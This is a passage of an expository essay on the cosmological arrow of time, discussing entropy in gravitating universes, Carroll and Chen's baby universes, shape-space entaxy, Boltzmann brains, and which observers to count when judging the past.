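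Some physicists have concluded that Boltzmann's entropy makes no sense for gravitating systems. Lazarovici and Reichert instead attribute the problem to using the volume V as a macro-variable, which groups evenly spread particles with tight clusters even though the two look quite different. This makes little difference for an ordinary gas in a box, because the clustered microstates take up a negligible part of phase space, but with gravity they take up most of it.

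They use three macro-variables instead:

- E, the total energy, which never changes.
- I, the moment of inertia, which adds up each particle's mass times its squared distance from the centre of mass. For the free gas, it is the size y multiplied by the total mass.
- U, the size of the potential energy, which adds up Gm²/r over all pairs of particles.

The kinetic energy is E + U, so a large U means that the particles are both tightly clustered and fast. Fixing U also removes the infinity, because no two particles can then be closer than Gm²/U. The entropy comes out as

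S ≈ (3N/2) k (log(E + U) + log I) + constant.

The log I term comes from the positions, as it did for the free gas. The other term comes from the momenta in the same way, since they lie on a sphere whose radius is proportional to √(E + U).

The entropy can therefore grow without limit in two ways. It rises by about 1.04k per particle when the system expands enough to double I, and by the same amount when particles cluster and heat up enough to double the kinetic energy. Dense star clusters do both at once, as their cores contract and heat up while stars on the outskirts fly away.

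Lazarovici and Reichert could not calculate the volume exactly, but they prove an upper and a lower limit on it. The entropies from these two limits differ by about 5k per particle when E is not negative, so the limits alone guarantee an increase in entropy only after (E + U) × I has grown about 28-fold. The proof of the lower limit also assumes strong clustering, meaning that √I × U is at least 4 log(N) × N^2.5 in units of Gm^2.5. For a uniform ball of particles, √I × U is only about 0.46 × N^2.5, which is about 60 times too small for a thousand particles. The formula is therefore least certain for smooth states. The upper limit still holds for them, so their entropy may be lower than the formula gives, but not much higher.

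### One smallest size

How I changes follows from a standard result in mechanics, the Lagrange-Jacobi equation. The rate of change of I itself changes at the rate

4(E + U) − 2U = 4E + 2U.

The first term comes from the particles' motion, which carries them apart, and the second from their attraction, which pulls them back. Without gravity, U is zero and the rate is constant, which gives the parabola of the free gas. With gravity, the rate varies but is always positive if E is zero or more, so the graph of I curves upwards at every moment. The mathematician Harry Pollard proved in 1967 that I also grows without limit in both directions of time, so it has exactly one minimum.

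The condition on the energy matters because two particles that circle each other forever have E = −U/2, so the rate is zero and I never changes.

The mathematician Donald Saari (1971), and later Christian Marchal and Saari (1976), worked out what happens in the long run for any energy. In the ordinary case, the distance between two particles stays bounded if they belong to the same cluster, grows roughly as t^(2/3) if they belong to neighbouring clusters in the same group, and grows in proportion to t if they belong to different groups. When time increases a thousandfold, the distance between neighbouring clusters grows about a hundredfold and the distance between groups about a thousandfold. Lazarovici and Reichert compare this to galaxies forming while the universe expands.

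The other possibility is super-hyperbolic escape, in which the smallest distance between particles shrinks to zero and the largest grows faster than t. Entropy increases in this case too, but in some of these histories particles get infinitely far apart in a finite time, after which Newton's laws don't determine what happens.

### From size to entropy

The theorem that I has a single minimum does not prove that the entropy has one, because the entropy also depends on U, which rises and falls as particles pass one another. Lazarovici and Reichert exclude collisions and very close encounters, so that U stays bounded and does not change too fast. They then expect (E + U) × I to follow roughly the same curve as I. In support, they cite simulations by Barbour, Koslowski and Mercati of a thousand particles with zero energy and random starting conditions, in which I × U lay close to a parabola with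 one minimum.

A thousand particles in a uniform ball with zero total energy show why close encounters cause trouble. If the distance between just two of them shrinks to about 1/600,000 of the ball's radius, U doubles and the formula adds about 1,000k to the entropy of the whole universe. The entropy falls again when the two separate. The formula gives such a large increase because in most microstates with that value of U, all the particles share the extra kinetic energy, although here only two have it.

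Such fluctuations matter less over long periods. I eventually grows as t², and this growth adds about 2.1k per particle to the entropy each time t doubles, as in the free gas. Entropy would fall over that period only if E + U dropped to less than a quarter of its earlier value.

### Naive evidential reasoning with gravity

Someone who knows only E, I and U would still conclude that entropy is lowest now. As in the free gas, the inward and outward motions almost cancel in most microstates, so I is close to its minimum. For a universe with zero energy, the typical time between now and the smallest I is about

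√(2/(3N)) × √(I/U).

The second factor is roughly the time the particles would take to fall together from rest. If that time is ten billion years, a thousand particles would typically have their smallest size within about 260 million years of now, and 10²⁴ particles within about three days.

How often this conclusion is right depends on the cut-off, as it did for the free gas. It is nearly always right if we count complete macrostates and nearly always wrong if we follow whole histories. Lazarovici and Reichert acknowledge that this ambiguity formally remains. Gravity gives the model clusters and a more plausible kind of entropy, but it does not determine the share of observers for whom the method works.

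### New universes from empty space

Carroll and Chen ask what a universe with gravity looks like when its entropy is high. A large enough cloud of gas collapses into a black hole, and a black hole of a million solar masses has more entropy (about 10⁸⁹ k) than all the ordinary matter in the visible universe (about 10⁸⁸ k). But black holes slowly evaporate, and the radiation they give off spreads out and has even more entropy. Carroll and Chen conclude that nearly every starting state ends as almost empty space. Given the small vacuum energy that astronomers have detected, this becomes de Sitter space.

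In their proposal, the universe keeps evolving after it becomes de Sitter space. De Sitter space has a tiny temperature, so any field in it fluctuates. If one of these fields is an inflaton, a field that can drive inflation, it will occasionally, by chance, reach a very high value throughout a microscopic patch of space, and the patch will start to inflate.

At high enough values, quantum jumps in the field are as large as its steady decline. The field then rises in some places, which expand faster than the rest, so inflation always continues somewhere. Cosmologists call this eternal inflation. Where the field falls, inflation stops, the field's energy turns into hot matter, and a region like ours begins. Physicists often use the term "baby universe" for a new region that separates completely from its parent.

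Carroll and Chen estimate that a patch of space about to inflate has an entropy of roughly 10¹² k, however much entropy the rest of space already has. This is tiny compared with the entropy of our universe. Each new universe therefore starts with low entropy, although its birth raises the total entropy.

This process happens in both directions of time from any starting state. As in the free gas, observers on the two sides would have opposite arrows of time, and each group would regard the other as living in its past. Someone inside a new universe sees a hot, dense, smooth beginning and rising entropy ever since. They are right that their surroundings began with very low entropy, but they cannot tell from observation how high the total entropy was at that time.

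Carroll and Chen argue that new universes are more likely to begin as an inflating patch than as an ordinary young universe, even though the patch has far less entropy. A random choice among all possible states would favor the ordinary universe, but they say new universes arise from empty de Sitter space. There, it is easier for a single wave of one field to reach a high value than for a vast number of particles to arrange themselves into a hot universe. They compare this to a gas that has just left a small corner of a box, which is more likely to be found immediately afterward in a slightly larger corner than spread evenly through the box. They add that it would be useful to examine the claim more quantitatively.

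### What the proposal lacks

Carroll and Chen estimate the probability of this process, for a patch of the right size, at 10 to the power of −10^(10⁵⁶), and suspect that this may be the "smallest positive number in the history of physics". They regard the figure as a minimum because they count only the effect of de Sitter space's temperature, and they argue that any probability above zero is enough given infinite space and time. They calculate the fluctuation in a fixed background and assume, without a theory of quantum gravity, that space would respond by inflating.

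In later work, Carroll relied on a different process, which Edward Farhi, Alan Guth and Jemal Guven had proposed in 1990, in which a bubble of inflating space tunnels into existence, stays briefly joined to its parent by a tiny throat, and then separates. The philosopher Christopher Weaver objects in *On the Carroll-Chen Model* (2013) that the 2004 proposal explicitly did without tunnelling, and that a theory with no settled account of how universes form cannot yet explain why ours began with low entropy. In a blog post, *The Arrow of Time in a Restless Universe*, Carroll recalls being fairly sure in 2004 that baby universes form, but says later studies of tunnelling made him doubt it. He still considers the hypothesis worth exploring.

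Even if the process creates new universes, they must also start with low entropy. Physicists assign low entropy to an inflating patch using a formula for de Sitter space, which is the same in every direction. *The Arrow Of Time In The Landscape* (2007) points out that a patch born with very irregular space would not have this low entropy. The proposal therefore needs an argument that new universes start out smooth, which is a large part of what it was meant to explain.

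In *Comment on "Spontaneous Inflation and the Origin of the Arrow of Time"*, Hrvoje Nikolić points out that entropy increases in both directions only from the moment at which it is lowest. From any other moment, it increases in one direction and decreases in the other. The moment of lowest entropy is therefore very untypical of its history, although Carroll and Chen present it as typical. Nikolić would drop the single minimum and let the arrow of time point in different directions in different regions.

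The same conflict arose for the free gas. Carroll and Chen pick a moment, take a typical state at that moment and follow it forward and backward in time. In effect, they apply naive evidential reasoning to that moment, and it gives the right answer there because they chose a typical state. It would give the wrong answer at nearly every other moment in the same history.

### Is there a highest entropy after all?

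Weaver's main argument is that entropy must have a limit. Raphael Bousso argued that in a space with positive vacuum energy, the entropy anyone can observe is at most 3π/Λ, where Λ is the cosmological constant, which measures the vacuum energy in the natural units of gravity. For our universe, this limit is about 10¹²² k, as mentioned earlier. Tom Banks proposed that the limit exists because such a universe has only a finite number of independent quantum states. Weaver thinks this is the best explanation available. If it is right, entropy cannot grow forever, and Boltzmann's argument about fluctuations applies again.

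The argument depends on moving from what one observer can see to everything that exists. Carroll and Chen accept that a limit may apply within a horizon, but they also count the entropy of regions that no single observer can see, and they assume that the universe can vary in infinitely many independent ways. Weaver notes that Bousso and colleagues later found exceptions to the limit in spaces with more than four dimensions, and is unsure whether the limit covers the original 2004 model. Until physicists know what the entropy of space consists of, neither side can prove its assumption.

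If entropy has no maximum, it is unclear what a typical starting state would be. Greene, Hinterbichler and colleagues (2009), in *Smooth Initial Conditions from Weak Gravity*, note that in such a theory any finite entropy is as natural, or as unnatural, as any other. The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin argues, more critically, that a universe with unlimited entropy has no typical state at all. Carroll accepts that this is a legitimate question. He and Chen tried to show that almost any state would lead to new universes, but if the number of separate universes can always grow, one can ask why there were not infinitely many to begin with. Carroll doesn't think this refutes the theory.

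Winsberg objects that the theory uses "universe" in two senses. The original universe supposedly starts in its highest-entropy state, de Sitter space, but the "universe" whose entropy never stops growing is the whole collection of universes, which has no highest-entropy state. He also questions whether this growth happens in time. If a baby universe separates completely, no interval of time connects events inside it with events in its parent or in other baby universes. Saying that the total entropy increases would then require a clock outside all the universes, an idea Carroll rejects. Weaver makes the same objection and adds that the growing entropy of a completely independent universe does not obviously count as its parent's.

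### Brains and baby universes

Winsberg doubts that the proposal achieves its aim of making ordinary observers more common than Boltzmann brains. Each new universe has one real big bang, but its endless future could produce countless brains with false memories of one. Branching makes counting observers more complicated but doesn't obviously change the result.

Carroll replies that a baby universe should be easier to make than an observer, because a bubble ready to inflate can be almost arbitrarily small, while an observer must be large enough to think. The estimates published so far do not support this. Carroll estimated the frequency of a brain in de Sitter space at about exp(−10⁶⁶), which is far larger than the 2004 figure for inflation, although the 2004 figure was a minimum and concerned a different process. He admits that the count is hard to define once space has split into separate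 pieces.

Carroll and Chen also argue that, regardless of how often inflation starts, it produces an infinite volume of habitable space once it does, so most observers should live in its aftermath. But that space eventually empties and becomes de Sitter space too, which then produces an infinite number of brains. We need a cut-off to compare the infinite number of ordinary observers with the infinite number of brains.

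### A nap in an inflating universe

The obvious cut-off is again a date, which we then move later and later. Guth and the cosmologist Vitaly Vanchurin found that this has a strange consequence.

Suppose people all over an eternally inflating universe each flip a fair coin and then go to sleep, for one hour if it lands heads and eleven hours if it lands tails. They can't tell when they wake how long they slept. Inflation keeps producing new regions, so the number of people who have taken part in this experiment keeps growing. For simplicity, suppose this number doubles every hour.

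Before going to sleep, everyone should assign a probability of one half to a short nap. Among the people who have woken up before the cut-off, the short sleepers fell asleep at least one hour before it and the long sleepers at least eleven hours before it. The number of participants doubled ten times in the ten hours between those two times, so the short sleepers who have woken outnumber the long sleepers by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to one. Someone who wakes up and reasons from this count should be 99.9 percent sure of having slept for an hour, although the coin was fair and they have learned only that they woke up.

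A later cut-off makes no difference, because new participants keep joining and those who got tails most recently are always still asleep. For the same reason, raising the limit on the size of the free gas did not help.

Bousso and three colleagues argued from cases like this that time must end at the cut-off, so some of the sleepers never wake. Guth and Vanchurin disagreed. They held that time goes on forever, everyone wakes up, and the probabilities depend on which clock defines the cut-off.

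A person's weight in the count depends heavily on the choice of clock. At the energies in Carroll and Chen's model, inflating space grows about twentyfold in volume every 10⁻⁴⁰ seconds or so. If the cut-off uses ordinary time, sleeping for one second longer reduces a person's weight by a factor of more than exp(10⁴⁰). Another clock measures how much the space around each person has expanded. Our universe expands slowly, so on that clock sleeping for an extra billion years reduces a person's weight by only about a fifth.

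### Who is right in an inflating universe

In Carroll and Chen's universe too, naive evidential reasoning implies that entropy is lowest now, which is wrong for ordinary observers but right for most fluctuated ones. A simple example shows how the cut-off determines the number of each.

Suppose the number of universes doubles every period. Each universe has one ordinary observer soon after it forms, then no others for a thousand periods. After that, a billion fluctuated observers appear in it every period.

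If we follow any one universe through its whole history, the fluctuated observers outnumber the ordinary one without limit, and naive evidential reasoning is right for nearly everyone. If we instead count everything before a certain date, nearly all the universes are too young to have any fluctuated observers. There is only about one fluctuated observer for every 5 × 10²⁹¹ ordinary ones, and this reasoning is wrong for nearly everyone. In a more realistic model, old universes also keep growing and producing more brains, so the result depends on whether new universes appear fast enough to outpace them.

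Counting by date would give Carroll and Chen the result they want. But it requires a date that applies to all the universes at once, and Winsberg and Weaver point out that there is no such date if baby universes separate completely.

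## A gravitating universe described by shapes alone

One way to avoid choosing a cut-off is to make the total measure finite. Between 2013 and 2015, Barbour, Tim Koslowski and Flavio Mercati developed a description of a gravitating universe that does this by leaving out size, because nothing exists outside the universe to measure it against. We can infer from the redshift of distant light that the universe is twice as large as it was at some earlier date, but we cannot observe how large it was then.

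### From positions to shapes

Describing the positions of N particles takes 3N numbers. Three of these specify the position of the whole system, three its orientation and one its size. The other 3N − 7 describe its shape, and the space of all possible shapes is called shape space.

For three particles, 9 − 7 = 2 numbers remain, such as two angles of the triangle they form. Each triangle can be represented by a point on a sphere, with the equilateral triangle at the north pole and its mirror image at the south pole. On the equator, the three particles lie in a straight line, and at three points on it, two of the particles coincide. A history of this small universe is a curve on the sphere, a succession of triangles with no times assigned to them.

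The theory allows only universes with no overall rotation and a total energy of zero. Overall rotation would need a fixed background to rotate against, and the value of any nonzero energy would depend on the unit of time.

Even so, a shape and the direction in which it is changing do not determine a history under Newton's laws. The history also depends on how the particles' motion is divided between changing the system's size and changing its shape. Every history with zero energy has exactly one central time, when the size is momentarily not changing. None of the motion then goes into changing the size, so the shape and its direction of change at that time determine the whole history. *Entropy and the Typicality of Universes* calls this shape and direction mid-point data. Each history has one set of mid-point data, so counting the sets counts every history once.

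### Why the total is finite

The sphere of triangles has a finite area, 4π if its radius is 1. But the particles' momenta at each shape can be arbitrarily large, so the measure on shapes and momenta together is still infinite.

A symmetry of Newtonian gravity called dynamical similarity removes this remaining infinity. Suppose we double every momentum at the central time and shrink the universe to a quarter of its size. The same sequence of shapes follows, but it runs eight times as fast. Nobody inside could notice, because their rulers and clocks change in the same proportions. Barbour, Koslowski and Mercati therefore treat all such copies as a single history, which leaves only the direction of change. For a triangle, the possible directions form a circle of length 2π, so the total is

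4π × 2π = 8π² ≈ 79,

or half of that if a curve and its reversal count as the same history. The total is finite for larger numbers of particles too.

Merging the copies requires a rule for comparing momenta at different shapes, which in turn requires a way to measure distances between shapes. The laws do not specify how to measure these distances, so the theory takes the usual distance through which the particles move, weighted by their masses, and divides it by the size of the whole system. The paper defends this as the simplest choice.

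It then gives every history the same probability, because the law of motion offers no reason to prefer one solution to another. The paper acknowledges that no accumulated evidence supports this assumption, since no one has watched many universes evolve, and proposes testing it by its predictions. Lazarovici and Reichert doubt that indifference justifies the measure, but accept it provisionally, to be judged by what it explains.

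### Shape complexity

Shape complexity measures how clustered the particles are. It is the ratio of two average distances between them. The largest separations dominate the first average and the smallest dominate the second, so the ratio is large when tight groups lie far apart. In the notation used for Newtonian gravity, it is proportional to √I × U. Enlarging the whole system makes √I larger and U smaller by the same factor, so the complexity does not change.

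Three equal particles have the lowest complexity when they form an equilateral triangle. The complexity is only 1.07 times that minimum for a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5, and 1.18 times for three evenly spaced particles in a line. It rises to 3.3 times the minimum if two particles are ten times closer to each other than to the third, and to 28 times if they are a hundred times closer.

Complexity is lowest near the central time and rises in both directions from it, with fluctuations. Long after the central time, √I grows in proportion to time, while U stays roughly constant once the particles have formed lasting clusters. The graph of complexity is therefore roughly V-shaped, while the graph of I alone is closer to a parabola. *Entropy and Cosmological Arrows of Time* (2021) shows this pattern in Jerome Barkley's simulation of 1,000 equal particles.

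The forces push the universe towards clumpier shapes. As Lazarovici and Reichert explain, the negative of the complexity acts as the potential energy for changes of shape. In Boltzmann's account, by contrast, no force drives a system towards higher entropy.

### How smooth is a typical central time?

For three equal particles, the areas on the sphere give the distribution of complexity at the central time. About 92 percent of the histories have a central shape with less than twice the minimum complexity, and about 0.2 percent have one with more than ten times the minimum.

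*Entropy and the Typicality of Universes* reports random samples for five different numbers of particles. As the number grows, the sampled complexities bunch closer to the minimum. From this and the three-particle case, Lazarovici and Reichert conclude that for large N nearly all the measure lies below twice the minimum complexity, but they note that nobody has rigorously proved it. They describe a typical central state as very homogeneous, which would make the smooth early universe an ordinary outcome of the laws, with no need for a special postulate.

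"Homogeneous" has a limited meaning here. When the chosen measure gives equal weight to every arrangement of a large number of particles, the typical arrangement is a cloud whose density follows a bell curve. Its complexity is only about 5 percent above that of an evenly filled ball, which has practically the minimum complexity. But at the particles' root-mean-square distance from the centre, the cloud is only 22 percent as dense as at the centre. Low complexity rules out tight clumps but allows the density to vary greatly. The three physicists hope their approach could explain why the oldest light in the universe has the same temperature in all directions to about one part in 100,000, but that would take a stronger result than low complexity.

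### From typical histories to where we are

This measure assigns probabilities to whole histories, not to our possible locations within a history. Lazarovici and Reichert nevertheless think it justifies concluding that we are probably well away from the central time, because typical universes are smooth at their central times and ours is now full of galaxies and stars.

We can test this by comparing histories that have the same complexity as ours at some moment. In a three-particle universe, suppose the complexity is now ten times the minimum. Only about 0.2 percent of histories were at least that clumped at their central time. In the other 99.8 percent, the complexity is lower at the central time and eventually rises without limit in both directions, so it passes ten times the minimum at least once on each side. If we count passages, an observer who sees this much clumping and believes that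 the universe is at its central time is almost certainly wrong.

The case is much stronger with more particles. For 1,000 particles in ten clumps of 100, with each clump a hundredth as wide as the whole system, the complexity is about eleven times the minimum. Fewer than one history in 10³⁰⁰⁰ has a central state like this, but typical histories reach the same complexity later.

The free gas gave the opposite result because histories with a larger minimum size had overwhelmingly more weight. When size no longer counts, those extra histories disappear, and the weight falls steeply as the central state becomes more clumped. Naive evidential reasoning is then wrong for nearly everyone in a clumped universe.

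One of the two assumptions remaining in this test is that each passage counts once. We could instead weight passages by how long they last, but this would change the result only if the exceptional histories stayed at that complexity for roughly 10³⁰⁰⁰ times as long as typical ones.

The other is that the observer knows how clumped the whole universe is. Someone who knows only a small part of it has much weaker evidence, because one clump of 100 particles in an otherwise smooth central state is far less rare than ten such clumps. The chance of one clump is still below one in 10³⁰⁰, but it depends on the clump's size and hardly at all on how orderly the rest of the universe is. The argument therefore does not exclude small groups of particles, or Boltzmann brains, that come together by chance at the central time.

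### How much depends on the chosen distance

The measure of a region of shape space depends strongly on how distances between shapes are defined, because it multiplies one factor of distance for each dimension. For 1,000 particles, shape space has 2,993 dimensions. If a different rule made distances only 1 percent longer among clumped shapes than among smooth ones, the measure of clumped shapes would grow by a factor of 1.01²⁹⁹³, or nearly nine trillion, relative to that of smooth ones.

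Even the finite total depends on the rule. *Entropy and the Typicality of Universes* requires that enlarging the whole universe not affect the rule. We could multiply the paper's distances by the shape complexity and still meet this requirement. For three particles, the weight of each small area on the sphere would then rise with the square of the complexity. When two particles are close together, the complexity is inversely proportional to their separation r, so its square is proportional to 1/r². The area of the shapes with a separation near r is proportional to r², so each halving of r would add about the same amount to the total. Since r can be halved indefinitely, the total would be infinite, and most of the measure would lie on tight pairs.

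The paper's rule is simpler than this one, which is a reason to prefer it. But simplicity is the only reason offered in advance, and the conclusion that typical universes begin smooth depends on it.

The paper tries to support its argument with predictions. Three particles typically end up as a pair orbiting each other and a third that escapes. In about 5,000 simulated histories, the final shape of the pair's orbit was related to the complexity at the central time. The angle between the long axis of that orbit and the third particle's direction also followed a different pattern when the central complexity was above 1.5 times the minimum. Observers in such a universe could therefore check whether its central state was typical. The paper calls the prediction weak, and nobody has yet derived one that astronomers could test.

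### Entaxy and entropy

Barbour, Koslowski and Mercati replace the entropy of the universe with a quantity they call entaxy, from the Greek for "towards order". The entaxy at any moment is the share of all histories that had, at their *central time*, the same complexity as the universe has at that moment. Entaxy is therefore high near the central time and falls in both directions away from it, while entropy is supposed to rise.

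Lazarovici and Reichert object that entaxy is not a Boltzmann entropy. Boltzmann's definition uses a measure that stays the same over time, whereas entaxy applies a measure defined only at the central time to later states. The laws preserve volume only for size and shape together, so as the universe grows and the size part of the volume increases, the shape part must shrink. Histories converge on clumped shapes, which act as attractors. Falling entaxy therefore does not contradict Boltzmann's argument that entropy rises.

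We cannot fix this by calculating an ordinary entropy from complexity alone. Enlarging every arrangement with a given complexity gives the same set of arrangements, but it should also multiply the set's phase-space volume, which is possible only if that volume is zero or infinite. Lazarovici and Reichert conclude that anyone who treats size as meaningless must either limit entropy to parts of the universe or explain why the entropy of the whole universe is so useful.

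The three physicists choose the first option. Each cluster's own gravity holds it together, and the rest of the universe supplies units for describing it, so each cluster can have an ordinary entropy. In their account, clusters form on both sides of the central time, and the entropy within nearly all of them then rises in the direction away from that time. Their example is globular clusters, which typically contain about a million stars and slowly lose some of them.

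Barbour has since become more cautious about entaxy. *Entropy and Cosmological Arrows of Time* also considers universes that begin with zero size. For these universes, it calls the value of entaxy questionable and relies on the growth of complexity and the formation of clusters.

### Zeh's objections

In *Comment on the “Janus Point” Explanation of the Arrow of Time*, Zeh (2016) called the proposal trivial. Objects placed in a limited region soon fly apart in both directions of time, as in Guth's version of the free gas. Zeh argued that the two arrows of time come from this improbable starting condition, since a finite number of objects scattered through infinite space would never be found together in a finite region. He added that an even distribution of matter is improbable under gravity, and that size does have physical meaning because Planck's constant provides an absolute unit of phase-space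 volume.

Barbour, Koslowski and Mercati (2016), in *Janus Points and Arrows of Time*, replied that all but a negligible set of histories in their model have a central time, wherever one starts the calculation. This answers Zeh's first point, since the single minimum of size follows from the equations. They also noted that his picture of objects scattered at random needs a probability distribution over infinite space, and that a "finite region" assumes a standard of length outside the universe. Without such a standard, only ratios of distances within the universe remain, which is why they use complexity.

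The same reply does not show that the central state is smooth. The equations guarantee a central time whether the universe is clumped or smooth, so any answer to Zeh's complaint about the even distribution of matter must come from the measure. Barbour and colleagues argue that separate quantum states require some kind of confinement, which the universe lacks. They expect Planck's constant to emerge within parts of the universe, but their quantum equation for the whole universe is tentative.

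### A measure that depends on the date

Gryb (2020), in *New Difficulties for the Past Hypothesis*, raises a more general problem. The phase-space measure is the only smooth measure that stays constant in time whatever the forces are, but it changes under dynamical similarity. It gives a set of universes a different weight when they are all enlarged, although nobody inside could tell the difference. Gryb concludes that a measure must either count indistinguishable universes as different or depend on the time at which one applies it. As an example of how strong this time dependence can be, he cites conflicting estimates of the probability of inflation, which he puts 85 orders of magnitude apart.

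Gryb uses the argument against the Past Hypothesis. Its supporters want the special beginning to be the only source of asymmetry in time, but a measure that changes with the date could be a second source. They would also need a principle for choosing the date.

The shape-space measure faces the same choice of date, because a typical universe is smooth at whichever date we spread probability evenly over the shapes. Suppose we choose a date long after the central time, when the universe has grown a millionfold. A typical universe would then be smooth at that date, and the clumped universes that the original count makes typical would be rare. If we choose the present instead, we get something very like naive evidential reasoning.

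*Entropy and the Typicality of Universes* answers that the central time is not arbitrary. Every history has exactly one, and far from that time the particles' motions are strongly correlated with their positions, so nobody can choose the two independently. This is a good reason to prefer the central time, but it does not show that an even spread at that time describes the real universe. The even spread is an extra assumption, much like the one that accompanies the Past Hypothesis, though it does not require the universe to begin in an exceptional macrostate.

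In his 2025 thesis, Gryb accepts the dependence on the date and uses it to explain the arrow of time. In his version, the rate at which the measure shrinks is zero at the central time and increases away from it, and observers near an attractor typically see smooth states in their past. He finds that this holds for a class of measures, so the result depends less on the choice of a particular one.

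Gryb also discusses a gap in the general argument. The phase-space measure is the only one that stays constant under all possible forces, but a particular law might preserve others. He accepts that one can construct such a measure from a suitable conserved quantity, which then serves as an outside clock. He thinks this is impractical for a gravitating universe, where no part is ever completely isolated and such quantities are extremely hard to find. But he grants that nothing yet singles out one date-dependent measure as the right one, and he leaves finding it as an open problem.

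## Which observers to count, and why it matters

Naive evidential reasoning is right for most observers who use it if the universe has a maximum entropy and endless time, but it is wrong at almost every date if a typical history has a single entropy minimum and a lasting arrow of time.

| Universe | Typical history | When naive evidential reasoning is right |
|---|---|---|
| Eternal, with a maximum entropy | equilibrium with rare dips | for nearly all observers |
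| Low-entropy beginning, maximum entropy, endless future | one long rise, then equilibrium with rare dips | for nearly all observers, unless the future ends early enough |
| Free gas or gravitating particles in infinite space | one minimum, with entropy rising in both directions | at almost no date in any one history, but in nearly all states of any one size |
| Gravitating universe described by shapes | smooth central time, with clumps forming in both directions | for almost nobody who sees a clumped universe |

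If space is infinite, the answer depends on whether we ask about whole histories or about all the states that look like the present one. Lazarovici and Reichert argue that we should ask about histories first.

### Typical histories first

Their argument has four steps:

1. Work out what kind of history the laws make typical, without using any evidence about the present.
2. If nearly all histories have a lasting arrow of time, conclude that ours very probably has one too.
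3. In a history with an arrow, the present macrostate developed from one with lower entropy. Only a tiny fraction of the microstates that fit the present macrostate have such a past, so the actual microstate must be one of these exceptions.
4. Naive evidential reasoning assumes that the actual microstate is not an exception. It therefore gets the past wrong. It still gets the future right, because the actual microstate has an ordinary future.

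None of these steps relies on the Past Hypothesis. Its supporters reject naive evidential reasoning because they believe the universe began in a special macrostate. Lazarovici and Reichert reply that the existence of an arrow of time is reason enough to reject such reasoning, however the arrow arose. They say the debate is about whether the Past Hypothesis is an axiom, not whether some version of it is true.

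The argument doesn't assume its conclusion, because its first step requires no belief about our own past. It can look circular because it uses what is typical among histories to overrule what is typical among microstates, and both judgments normally come from the same phase-space measure. For the free gas, the first step doesn't even need a measure, since every history in which the particles move has an arrow.

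The weak point is that we can't infer from an arrow of time where we are in our history. A gas three days after its central time also has an arrow, and an observer there would be right to think that entropy was lowest about now. Lazarovici and Reichert answer that the method would be wrong "almost all the time", except in a very special period near the minimum. Their answer relies on a self-locating belief that our date is an ordinary one among all the dates in our history. They grant that the theory might still need a form of the Past Hypothesis to place us high on the entropy curve, but they see no obvious reason to expect that we are near the minimum.

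The free gas provides such a reason. Each history passes through a given size only twice, once while contracting and once while expanding. An observer who knows the size therefore has to work out which history they are in, but does not have to choose among endlessly many dates within it. Under the simplified density used earlier for the cut-offs, fewer than one in 10⁴³⁰⁰ of the states of size 10,000 belong to a history with a smallest size below 100. To conclude that the gas was once much smaller, we need another way to weigh histories, which the four steps do not provide. Lazarovici and Reichert concede that "a certain ambiguity remains" in the formal argument, and turn to the finite measure on shapes partly to remove it.

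### Three kinds of reasoning

Goldstein and colleagues separate three uses of probability that people often run together.

We can work out mathematically what follows from a measure. One such result, which they think should not be controversial, is that most states of a given size lie near their central times.

Evidential reasoning means using what we observe to decide how strongly to believe something, and it has no clear-cut rules. One procedure is naive evidential reasoning, which is attractive because of the success of statistical mechanics. It has been found to work extremely well for reasoning about the future but to be "quite deficient" for the past.

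In theoretical reasoning, we take a theory as given and ask how much it explains. On one view, a theory explains a phenomenon if the phenomenon occurs in the overwhelming majority of the histories the theory allows.

The distinction shows where the argument for a Past Hypothesis goes beyond the mathematics. Only the evidential procedure takes the argument from a theorem about volumes to a belief about yesterday. Anyone who rejects that procedure can accept the theorem and still believe that entropy was lower yesterday. Goldstein and colleagues do this because they think records such as fossils support a lower-entropy past before we have any theory of microstates.

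Theoretical reasoning does not need the evidential procedure. Entropy rises away from the central time in every history of the free gas, so the model explains why there is an arrow of time. Goldstein and colleagues ask, "who can ask for anything more?" One could ask why we find ourselves so far along the arrow, and they raise a version of this question themselves.

### A puzzle and a missing paper

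In a typical history of Carroll and Chen's model, galaxies, planets and life form over billions of years, much as they did here. But most of the microstates that fit our present macrostate are close to their central times, perhaps within minutes. This suggests that macrostates like ours usually do not develop over billions of years. Both claims come from theoretical reasoning, so rejecting the evidential procedure doesn't remove the conflict.

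Goldstein and colleagues say that a closer analysis leads to a condition rather than a contradiction: a theory of this kind can work without a past hypothesis only if entropy has no upper limit. In a 2016 paper, they announced a sequel containing the argument, *From Infinity to Here*. Goldstein's website, *Home Page of Sheldon Goldstein*, lists publications as recent as 2025, including the 2016 paper but not the sequel, so the sequel has probably not appeared.

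We can reconstruct one reason for the condition. If entropy has a maximum, phase space ordinarily has a finite total volume. Averaged over all possible histories, the time spent in a macrostate is then proportional to its volume. The present macrostate is about exp(10¹⁰¹) times larger than the early one, as calculated earlier, so at most about one part in exp(10¹⁰¹) of the time spent in it can fall, say, a billion years after such a beginning. Nearly every occurrence of our macrostate would then arise without the long development that produced ours.

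This calculation, unlike the argument for the undisturbed box, doesn't require each history to explore the whole phase space. If the total volume is infinite, both shares of time are zero and their ratio is undefined. Unlimited entropy therefore removes the obstacle this calculation poses, but it doesn't show that most occurrences of our macrostate have a long past. The calculation also doesn't apply to the finite measure on shapes, because that measure changes over time.

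### When observers can exist

Lazarovici and Reichert's phrase "almost all the time" covers every date in an endless history, but after the last star has burned out there may be no observers left to draw false conclusions about the past. Eddington excluded dates without observers when he considered Boltzmann's universe, and we can do the same here. The result then depends on what limits the habitable period.

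Life might be possible only at certain times after the minimum. In the simplified gas, we counted a state as near the minimum if it was within 2 units of time of it. If observers could live only during the first 10 units after the minimum, naive evidential reasoning would be right for 20 percent of that period. It would always be right if they could live only during the first 2 units, and never if they could live only from 5 to 50 units. These results don't depend on how long the universe lasts after the period in which observers can live.

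This kind of limit probably doesn't help naive evidential reasoning in a universe like ours. Under the method, the minimum was only about three days away for the gas of 10²⁴ particles, and even closer for a larger gas. If life were possible for ten billion years from the minimum onwards, the first three days would be less than a trillionth of that time. If life needs stars and planets, which take far longer to form, nobody would be alive in those three days.

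Alternatively, life might be possible only when the universe is in a certain kind of state. Suppose observers can exist in the gas whenever its size is between 100 and 10,000. This range has the same effect as the earlier ceiling on size, but it has a physical basis. Nearly all the weight belongs to histories whose smallest size is just under 10,000, so naive evidential reasoning is right for 99.5 percent of observers.

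Real life seems to need both suitable present conditions and a long past in which to evolve. If we defined observers as having such a past, we would count only people for whom naive evidential reasoning fails, so the count could not test that reasoning. Without that requirement, we have to count everyone whose surroundings match ours, and most microstates that fit those surroundings are near their central times.

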